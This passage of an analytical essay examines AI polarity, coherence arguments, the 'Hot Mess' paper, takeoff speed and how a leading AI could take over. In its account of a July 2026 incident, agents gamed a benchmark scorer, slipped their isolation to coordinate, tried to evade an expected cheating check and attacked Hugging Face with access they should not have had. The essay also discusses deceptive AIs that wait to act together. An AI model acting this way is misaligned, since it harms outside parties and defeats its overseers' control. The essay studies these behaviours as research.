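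A capability lead, the distance between two systems at one moment, is also hard to convert into time. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, 8 points equal more than six months of progress, but the measured gap was four months, presumably because the frontier moves in jumps. Some leads are much smaller. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, ProPakistani reported its score as 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro's as 160, a difference equivalent to about three and a half weeks of progress at that rate.

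### What a close race leaves out

The scores don't show that the world is safely multipolar, or even that no AI developer is close to dominating the others. GPT-4 led for a year, but at no point in that year could OpenAI have overruled a government. The length of a developer's lead on a benchmark therefore isn't enough to establish whether that developer is a pole.

One reason is that the index only covers models Epoch has been able to score. A company could keep its best system for internal research, and the index would miss it. OpenBrain does this in *AI 2027*, where America's allies are furious to discover they have been looking at obsolete models.

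Computing power matters too, because two actors with identical models are not equals if one can run ten times as many copies. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals an American model but still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. The scenario gives China 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain 20 percent and all American companies together 70 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a competitor can be only months behind the leader while having far fewer resources.

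An AI's power also depends on where it has been deployed, and an actor too weak to win a war can still be too dangerous to overrule. In the AI Futures Project story, the United States and China both shut down Agent-4, but over a dozen other countries adopt it, and many put it in charge of drones and missiles. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally would probably lose an all-out war, but they still get three-quarters of the universe because the American side isn't willing to accept the deaths that winning would involve.

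Something a little like this is already happening on a small scale. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A model that is half a year behind can still do damage, although breaking into browsers takes far less capability than resisting a state.

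The most obvious power that benchmarks leave out is that of states, which can seize data centres, block chip exports and arrest executives. As long as a government can do these things to every AI company on its territory, competition between those companies has more effect on who makes the money than on the number of poles. This would change if the government came to depend on a company's AI for its defence, and benchmarks would not measure that dependence.

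### Which polarity is safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several poles. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many coexist, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

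This argument works only if the chances are independent. If each of ten superintelligences independently has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, the probability that at least one does is about 65 percent. If every laboratory uses the same training methods, so that they all succeed or all fail, the probability is still 10 percent. One friendly AI among ten might also lose, because, as the AI Futures Project story points out, a misaligned AI can use harmful methods and doesn't need anyone's permission. In *AI 2027*, a second superintelligence doesn't help humanity, because neither AI cares about people and the two easily make a deal.

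The usual case for a single pole is that it can solve problems that rivals can't. Bostrom's examples were arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post that leans towards multipolarity, concedes that spreading advanced AI widely could give many actors the means to launch civilisation-threatening attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between superintelligences could kill people who had no part in them, and that if such wars were likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single AI might be better.

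However, nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. Bostrom noted that when a single country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it and its reformers can point to somewhere better. The forum post adds that an organisation with ultimate power would attract the people most ruthless in seeking that power.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely AIs are to share human values and how likely several of them are to fight, and nobody has good estimates of either. Moving from one arrangement to the other is also dangerous. A person might think a well-run singleton would be the best outcome and still oppose any attempt to build one, because nuclear-armed rivals who believed the attempt was about to succeed would have a reason to attack first.

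## Unified agency: when many AI systems count as one agent

A power that nobody can overrule might run one AI system or a million. The classic story assumes that either would be a single agent with its own goals. That assumption raises two questions: whether a single system pursues stable goals coherently, so that its actions on Monday and Friday serve the same ends, and whether many systems act together as one agent.

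Whether each system pursues a goal consistently and whether the systems together act as one agent can have different answers. A chess program pursues one goal very consistently, but ten thousand copies playing against each other don't act as one agent, because each is trying to beat its opponent. A company can pursue profit for decades even though its employees forget things, change their minds and quit.

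A pole has unified agency when its AI systems together act as one agent pursuing one stable set of goals. Unified agency must be assessed within each pole, because defining it as one agent running the whole world would make it imply unipolarity. Assessed this way, unified agency and unipolarity can occur separately. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the world of 2028 has two poles, each controlled by a single AI with its own goals. Conversely, one organisation could dominate the world with dozens of very different AI systems that have no goal in common. One pole might also be unified while its rival is not, so a claim about unified agency should specify which pole it describes.

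The goals also have to belong to the systems. If a manager combines the work of many single-task programs, as in Eric Drexler's picture of AI services, the plan belongs to the manager rather than to the programs.

### Why a capable system might have consistent goals

The usual reason for expecting a single capable AI to have stable goals is the coherence argument, which has three premises.

1. Anyone can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent.
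2. Pressure removes exploitable agents. Competitors take their money, developers retrain them, or the agents notice the problem and correct it themselves.
3. An agent that nobody can exploit acts as if it maximises utility. In other words, there is some way to give every outcome a number so that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected number.

If all three are true, the capable AIs that remain will behave as though each had a fixed goal, which the classic story requires.

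The standard illustration of the first premise is a money pump. Suppose an AI rents data centres for a company. It prefers Norway to Texas, Texas to Japan, and Japan to Norway, and it will pay $1,000 to move to a site it prefers. It starts with a contract in Texas. A broker offers Norway, then Japan, then Texas, and the AI pays $1,000 each time because it prefers the new site to its current one. It now has its original contract and $3,000 less, and the broker can repeat the same offers.

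No set of numbers could describe these preferences, because Norway's number would have to be higher than Texas's, Texas's higher than Japan's, and Japan's higher than Norway's.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a money pump needs a broker who knows about the cycle and keeps offering the right trades, and the losses have to be large enough for somebody to care. A company that lost $3,000 this way would presumably fix its AI's preferences among data centres, but it would have no reason to fix an inconsistency that never cost it money.

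### What the theorems prove

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the step from utility to goals in 2018. He pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can cover whole histories of the world. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all the others. Likewise, the AI with the data centres might simply value going from Texas to Norway to Japan and back while paying $1,000 a time. We call it exploited only because we assume that it cares about money and contracts and is indifferent to the trip.

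So "acts as if it maximises utility" rules out no behaviour unless we specify what the utility is about. The classic story depends on an AI having goals about the state of the world, such as how much computing power it controls. The theorem doesn't show that an AI will have such goals, and Shah thought anyone who expects them needs a different reason.

Katja Grace replied in 2021 that the arguments still describe a force towards goals. She accepted that a twitching robot is consistent in Shah's sense, but argued that a system with conflicting preferences about outcomes loses things it wants. It therefore has a reason to remove the conflicts, and each one it removes makes it more like an agent with a goal. This seems right, but it establishes the direction of the force and very little about its strength, and it applies only to systems that already have preferences about the world.

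The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the third premise in 2023. He argued that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else make choices that leave it worse off for certain, although people often cite theorems as proof of this. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that an agent's preferences obey several rules and proves that a utility function can then represent those preferences. It does not prove that an agent that breaks the rules will lose anything.

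One of the rules is completeness, which requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose the AI has no preference between Norway and Texas, and still has none when Norway comes with an extra $1,000 fee, but prefers Norway without the fee to Norway with it. No utility function fits these preferences, because if Texas and Norway had the same utility, the AI would have to prefer Texas to Norway with the fee.

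A careless AI of this kind could lose money by swapping Norway for Texas and then Texas for Norway with the fee. An AI can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap, so nobody could drain its money through such trades, even though it still doesn't maximise utility. Thornley has since proposed deliberately using such gaps in preferences to build AIs that have no preference about whether people shut them down sooner or later.

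The coherence argument therefore gives some reason to expect that developers will remove inconsistencies that cause losses. It doesn't show that a very capable AI must have one fixed goal, let alone a goal that involves taking over.

### Measuring whether models fail consistently

Theory does not settle the question, so it helps to look at how existing systems behave. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines how AI models fail. A model with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, while a "hot mess" should fail differently each time, in ways that serve no goal.

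They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The total error is bias squared plus variance. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when there is no consistent mistake.

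The arithmetic is easiest to follow for one multiple-choice question scored by squared error, one of several versions they tried. The model's choice counts as 1 and the other options as 0. The correct answer is coded the same way, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of values.

| How the model answers | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
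|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right half the time, otherwise that wrong option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise that wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The most reliable of these three models is also the most "incoherent". This is possible because the measure depends on the composition of a model's errors, not on how many it makes.

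The models, all from 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues tested them on graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with length in every setting, whether the team sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them or programming tasks by how many actions it took. Models also did worse on the questions they reasoned about longest, so the pattern might reflect difficulty. To check, the team compared the longer and shorter halves of a model's attempts at each question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered.

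Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved the answers and made errors slightly less scattered for every model except Sonnet 4. Long attempts might therefore be a symptom of confused reasoning rather than its cause.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues called the second trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also made less consistent errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions as they got larger, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

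The team also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. This is a toy version of an AI learning to pursue a goal. Larger models were better at both aiming for the right point and staying on course, but their aim improved faster with size, and most of their remaining error came from straying off course.

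Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What the critics objected to

Within days, RobertM (2026) criticized the conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the paper defines "incoherence" technically but then relies on the word's ordinary meaning. RobertM also argued that the experiments don't support the paper's claims about future alignment problems and wouldn't have supported them even if the results had pointed the other way.

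The table above shows why the definition matters. A model that is right 99 times in 100 and otherwise makes the same mistake has an error-incoherence of 0.99, though it isn't incoherent in the ordinary sense. This property of the measure can't explain the result about length, because the models were less accurate on the long questions. But it does mean that a system can have a high score and still be extremely good at getting what it aims for.

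One critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anybody. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, thought that would be a much better position. He said he expected simple definitions and measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. That preference is reasonable, but a trend is useful only if it measures the right quantity. A commenter under RobertM's post wrote that the share of error due to variance has little or no connection with being an incoherent reasoner.

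Another commenter found the premise odd, since the industry is competing to build models that stay coherent over longer and longer tasks. The lengthening time horizons that METR measures suggest that models are getting better at this. Both findings can be true, because a model that used to fail at ten-minute tasks and now fails only at ten-hour ones would be far more coherent in the everyday sense, even if its remaining failures were more random.

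*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined, because the main one shows only a correlation between longer reasoning and more scattered errors. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects to treating incoherence as one thing, because at least three different mechanisms might produce it and each would need its own remedy.

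The biggest limitation of these experiments as evidence about unified agency is that people chose all the targets. The experiments measure how models miss the right answer to a science question, which is weak evidence about whether the models have goals of their own. A person with a lifelong ambition may still guess at random in a chemistry exam. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had well-specified objectives. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error would come to dominate as models improve. An AI that had learned a wrong goal from a badly chosen reward is close to what the classic story describes.

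Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory in 2023, when he wrote that most work on misalignment assumes smart AI will not be a "hot mess", meaning incoherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that most alignment researchers would accept this description of their work, and objects to his calling one scenario the common narrative when there are other threat models. Evidence of incoherence therefore counts against that scenario, but some other threat models do not require a coherent agent.

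### From one system to many

Even a perfect measure of coherence in single systems wouldn't settle whether a group of them acts as one agent. A group can be steadier than its members. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, so an average of 32 answers had about 3 percent of the variance of a single answer. The bias stayed the same. Thirty-two erratic copies that pool their answers can therefore behave like one consistent system, with whatever shared mistake they started with. (The team noted that this is often impractical for actions in the world, because nobody can take back the first 31 attempts.)

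A group can also be less coherent than its members. Suppose three AIs, each with consistent preferences, choose data centres by majority vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Norway | Texas | Japan |
| Second AI | Texas | Japan | Norway |
| Third AI | Japan | Norway | Texas |

Two of the three prefer Norway to Texas, two prefer Texas to Japan, and two prefer Japan to Norway. The group has the same circular preferences as the AI in the money pump, so the same broker could take its money. This is an old result about elections, usually credited to the Marquis de Condorcet, and it holds whether or not the voters are human.

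Identical copies with identical preferences would avoid this problem, so it matters how similar the leading AI systems are. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, calls a takeoff homogeneous if the AIs deployed during it are similar, and in 2020 he argued that this is likely. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a developer has a strong incentive to train one and run many copies. Competitors also tend to imitate what already works. The AIs would then share most of their design and perhaps nearly all of their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Hubinger expected such systems to cooperate very easily.

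Hubinger concluded from this that if one of the AIs is deceptive, meaning that it hides its real goals until it can safely act on them, then probably all of them are. They could wait for the best moment and turn on people together. A lone deceptive AI might have to act early to avoid being replaced by a system with different goals, but it has little reason to do so if its replacement would share its goals. There might then be no warning shot, which he defined roughly as a case where a deployed model causes obvious harm in the real world. This argument doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single winner.

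Commenters on Hubinger's argument asked what the systems would have in common. One expected AIs to share algorithms but to differ in the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. If fine-tuning shapes goals, a model trained to run a company and one trained to predict protein structures could end up with quite different goals. Hubinger replied that, once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a task and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. The commenter also asked why AIs that had learned the wrong goals would all learn the same ones.

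The same commenter pointed out that people are very similar too, and still go to war and fail to agree on a price. Even exact copies can come into conflict if their preferences are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. For example, two copies that each want "my task to succeed" want different tasks to succeed. Hubinger agreed that AIs would have preferences like this, but thought they would still be much more alike than people are. His main concern was bargaining between aligned and misaligned AIs, which would rarely happen if the AIs were all aligned or all misaligned.

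This objection seems the strongest to me­thods of counting copies as one agent, because it doesn't depend on any difference in design.

The commenters were also unconvinced about warning shots. People deceive each other over small things long before they could overthrow a government, so one would expect AIs to do so as well. Another participant compared the AIs to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. The sceptic accepted that an attempt to take over the world might not fail before one succeeds, but put the chance of a major warning shot, with a lot of damage and huge news coverage, at 60 percent. (That figure assumes gradual progress, and that AIs capable of such damage arrive before anyone has solved the problem.)

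### Twelve hundred agents and one test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of nearly identical AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices.

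About 95 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was very homogeneous in Hubinger's sense. OpenAI could stop them, so they were not a pole, but the incident shows what a group of copies can do without anyone organising them.

The agents had a common purpose. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed because the benchmark was flawed, and they wanted a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to find one. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

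They also shared a mistaken belief. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required, but they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would inspect their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and hoped that Hugging Face might hold information about it.

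METR had AI systems classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
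| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents wanted help with their own test. Because they all faced the same kind of test, the same actions usually helped both the individual agent and the group. On these figures, they look more like separate agents with the same problem than parts of a single agent.

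The agents that gave something up are harder to explain. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them, yet agents volunteered to run them. One agent with a lot of its budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment until others urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR also found no sign of agents trying to free-ride on the others' work.

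Indexical preferences should cause trouble in this situation, and to some extent they did. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their own chances, and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and gave in after another agent told it to honour its commitment. The agent that had invented one type of experiment dropped its own version just before finishing, because the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn. Parts of a single agent wouldn't need to recruit and shame each other. The agents put the group first more often than self-interested agents would, but usually when they had little to lose by it.

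The way the agents coordinated also suggests that copies of the same model couldn't just assume they knew what the others were doing. They claimed ownership of projects, told each other to hold off, and allowed vetoes. These rules sometimes worked well. One agent took over a missing agent's job only after announcing a countdown and waiting for objections. In another case, though, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Some agents overwrote each other's work. After one accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign messages cryptographically.

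Even so, the agents' similarity seems to have helped them cooperate. They often understood terse messages without context, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently within about five hours. But a researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate, and METR didn't investigate how much that contributed. The ease of cooperation is therefore weaker evidence for Hubinger's view than it first appears. The agents also acted on a short-term aim, in a way somebody was bound to notice, rather than waiting until they could no longer be stopped. The sceptical commenter had predicted roughly this.

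(METR's evidence has a weakness of its own. The records were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they warn that these may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.)

About 500 of the agents that communicated did not join the attack, but most of them probably never had to decide whether to join. The first message went up on 8 July and the attack took off on 11 July, by which time some of the early agents had finished. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. At most about fifty of the 533 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with their own tasks.

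METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided actions that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access it shouldn't have had. A third thought of emailing a researcher to ask for data, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the group for permission first.

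The agent that refused was almost certainly a copy of one of the two models that carried out the attack, so the same weights had produced different decisions. Sonnet 4 showed similar variation when Hägele and colleagues repeated a question about being disconnected, switching between two answers on almost every attempt. If copies vary this much, an operator can't count on all of them joining a conspiracy, but one refusal among hundreds of agents did nothing to stop this attack.

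## Does a fast takeoff leave one dominant power?

How well AIs would cooperate with copies and rivals matters most if several powers have AIs. The classic scenario assumes that only one does, usually on the grounds that takeoff would be fast. The best-known version of this argument, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, goes roughly like this.

1. In a technological race, the leading project is usually at least a few months ahead of the next one.
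2. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in less time than that.
3. The leader therefore finishes its takeoff before anyone else begins.
4. A project that has superintelligence while nobody else does can take control of the world.
5. It will use this advantage to stop the others from catching up.

If all of this is right, a fast takeoff ends in a singleton. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting years would probably leave several projects competing, and that one of moderate length could produce either outcome.

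### The gap and the takeoff

The first premise has some historical support. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik. A new leader on Epoch AI's index has typically stayed ahead for only about seven weeks, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. The premise is therefore more plausible for countries than for companies.

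The gap between the leading project and the second could change before a takeoff starts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it should shrink as more projects join the race, because newcomers fill the spaces between existing ones. It should grow if progress comes in unpredictable jumps, since the second project might wait a long time for its own jump. Such a jump could therefore help produce a single winner even if the takeoff that follows is slow.

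Theft could also close the gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez on a podcast that security experts at major AI companies think China has probably already penetrated their companies. A rival that can copy the leader's model has almost no lag in software, although it may still be short of chips.

The second premise requires a very fast takeoff. Training a new leading model currently takes about three months, so a takeoff that needed even one full training run would outlast a seven-week lead. The leader could finish before anyone else begins only if most of the improvement came from changes that don't require a long training run.

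But Bostrom's argument can hold without the second premise, because the lead only has to be long compared with the last and fastest part of the takeoff, not the whole of it. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote from his book, the follower starts six months after the leader. Each needs nine months to reach the "crossover point", after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower won't reach the crossover until month 15.

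The leader probably has little chance to pull away in the first nine months, before the crossover at which its AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Katja Grace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly.

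### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, capability doubles every *D* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader is then *L/D* doublings ahead, and so 2^(*L/D*) times as capable as the other.

With a four-month lead and a three-month doubling time, the leader is about 2.5 times as capable as the follower. If takeoff then cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the leader's advantage depends on what happens to the four-month lead.

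| Clock-time lead once capability doubles every two weeks | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| Still 4 months | about 400 times |
| 2 months | about 20 times |
| 1 month | about 4.5 times |
| 19 days (the lead shrinks in step with the doubling time) | about 2.5 times |

("Capability" here has to be something that can double, such as software efficiency. A leader whose software is 400 times as efficient is not necessarily 400 times as powerful.)

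Sammy Martin, who has written about how AI takeover scenarios differ, describes two extremes that correspond to the first and last rows. At one extreme, AI progress speeds up and the rest of the world stays the same. If AI compresses a century of progress into a year, a project that is a year ahead has the equivalent of a hundred-year lead today and could probably overrule everyone else. At the other extreme, everything speeds up equally, including how fast rivals copy, spy, hire and build. Getting a year ahead would then be as hard as getting a century ahead is now, and a single winner would be no more likely than it is today.

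Martin expects the truth to lie in between. A takeoff should speed up AI development more than the sharing of improvements, because sharing depends on people and institutions that AI can't accelerate as easily. He concludes that a faster takeoff makes a multipolar outcome less likely, but by a highly uncertain amount.

This seems right, and the table shows why the uncertainty is so large. The doubling time is the same in every row, but the leader's advantage ranges from 2.5 to 400 times depending on how much the lead shrinks, and nobody knows how much it would. Some kinds of copying are already much faster than research, since anyone can download an open-weight model in hours. Others are slow, because a rival that needs a new data centre still has to get permission to build it and find the electricity. The follower would also have its own AI researchers, less capable than the leader's but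 perhaps good enough to work out what the leader had done.

An accelerating takeoff helps the leader further if copying doesn't keep up. In the simple model of software research, with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, a project that stays four months ahead is about 10 times as efficient as its follower once its own efficiency has doubled ten times, and about 225 times as efficient after twenty doublings. The efficiency gap grows because the leader is always improving faster than the follower, as in Bostrom's example. The calculation ignores training time.

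### Software, chips and factories

What drives the takeoff also affects whether a lead shrinks. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by which inputs to AI development the AI improves.

A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms running on existing chips. The main delay is training and testing new models, and Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating. By default, such an explosion would concentrate power in one company or country. A laboratory that already has its data centres would need nothing more from outsiders, so it could keep the process secret.

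In the next type, AI improves both software and chip technology. Better chips must be manufactured before they can be used, which adds months or more to each round of improvement. The leader also needs partners. At present, an American company that designed a much better chip would probably need a Taiwanese firm to make it, using Dutch machines. Those firms could sell to the company's rivals, demand a share of the benefits, or refuse to cooperate.

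The third type, which Forethought calls a full-stack intelligence explosion, adds chip production. AI and robots would build more factories as well as better chips. Chip factories currently take years to build, so this type has the longest delays, and Forethought expects it to spread power across many countries and industries.

The two broader types could sustain acceleration even if software alone could not, so they are at least as likely as the software type. Forethought expects them to start more gradually but thinks they could eventually become very fast. Two takeoffs could therefore reach the same speed but leave very different numbers of powers, if one needs only a laboratory's existing computers and the other needs much of the world's industry.

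Even if an explosion depends on outside suppliers, it may not leave several powers. If a single country controlled the only machines that can make advanced chips, it could cut off everyone else, and a full-stack explosion would strengthen its position. A software explosion could also happen in several laboratories at once if their progress were only days apart. One type of explosion may also follow another, since a company that won the software race could use its AI to plan the industrial expansion and end up owning much of it.

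### A fast takeoff with three winners

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story, usually called the "Flash Economy", of a fast takeoff without a single winner.

On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency. To encourage people to use the currency, it releases open-source software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Developers use this to build decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which are businesses run by software. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. The DAOs soon find that better bargaining software earns them more money, so they buy computing power and start their own AI research.

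By day 90, many of them can predict and handle human institutions extremely reliably. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes particular companies more eager to do business with them. By day 150, DAOs have deals with almost every major company. One makes a fortune on the stock market and builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and most people are delighted.

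Early in the second year, a DAO gets every nuclear power to give up its weapons, using visits from armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that make more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. One of the three DAOs is expanding faster than the others, but they avoid a war by dividing the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. By the time people understand that the DAOs don't share their interests, it is too late to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity goes extinct.

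This is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale rather than a fast one, but it is fast enough that governments never coordinate a response. It still ends with three poles.

The outcome stays multipolar partly because CoinMart gives its software away, so dozens of organisations start from the same point. If the company had kept the software for its own trading, the story might have had one winner by day 150. The DAOs also copy each other quickly. Some begin leaking information around day 90, and others notice and do the same from about day 120, so a successful idea stays exclusive for only a few weeks. DAOs in different industries can also earn more by trading with one another than by fighting.

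These reasons are much weaker by the second year. If each factory builds five more a day, the number of factories grows about sixfold daily while resources last. A DAO that got one day ahead would have about six times as many factories as its rivals, and a DAO that expanded faster would widen its lead every day. From then on, the outcome depends on the agreement to divide the planet and on whether each DAO can fortify its sector before another attacks. In Critch's story, the DAOs fortify their sectors in case of a future war, so they don't entirely trust the agreement.

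The story shows that a takeoff can be fast without leaving one dominant power, but it doesn't show that this is likely. Critch accepts that a singleton could build the same cascade of factories, but he thinks several competing powers would be more likely to do so, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

### Whether a lead is enough to take over

Even a project that finishes first has to turn its lead into control, and its size is one obstacle. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, members discussed a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this requirement was too strong, because a project could steal what it needed or concentrate on defeating the strongest armies. Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the project with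 only a modest share of world output. It would have the equivalent of $10 trillion in a world economy then worth roughly $80 trillion. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. The point is weaker now that AI companies have much larger budgets, because a project that started with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion.

Christiano also thought that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a hugely successful firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing from everyone else. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research would suddenly become the most valuable resource in the world. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent without having produced anything new. He thought this was unlikely, especially if people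 saw it coming.

The historical evidence is mixed. One member of the reading group cited the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards as a case of decisive advantage. Others objected that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which they were largely immune, and that many local people had fought on their side. Kokotajlo later replied that an AI could win in a similar way, by advising one side in a war between humans and being in charge when it ended. His reply makes the comparison more useful, but the Spaniards' success still depended partly on luck that an AI might not have.

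Martin mentions Hitler, who had almost no resources in 1920 but had conquered much of Europe two decades later. Hitler's rise shows that somebody can start with very little and gain control of a powerful state. But Germany lost to a coalition, so the example doesn't show that such a state can take over the world.

"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series on superintelligence, *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive. If AI compressed a century of progress into a year, gaining a lead of that size would take only two and a half to three and a half months. But American soldiers in 1991 already had their advanced weapons and knew how to use them, while a laboratory three months ahead might have designs for such weapons and nobody to build them.

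One objection to the idea that a takeoff would leave one dominant power is that everyone else could combine against the leader. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2019) describes this objection before arguing against it. The objection draws on the Industrial Revolution, when a few nations became far stronger than the rest, but there were always several of them and they kept one another in check. Kokotajlo's reply involves a leader that hoards its ideas, but he admits in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was flawed. The objection is much more convincing for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. Governments can take months to agree on a statement, so they might struggle to form an alliance against an AI company in three weeks, particularly if they didn't know that its takeoff had begun.

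### When the leader would attack

A country that is able to take over the world may not want to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to take over the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, while America could still win automatically. The reading group was less sure that America could have won. One member argued that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it.

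Another member thought that a government would refuse a 50-50 gamble between ruling the world and destruction, but that an AI might accept it. People tend to be cautious about risks that large. An AI that valued the resources of the whole reachable universe and was indifferent to risk might consider the gamble worth taking.

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out more exactly when a leading AI would attack and when it would succeed. They imagine two power-seeking AIs and use three lengths of time:

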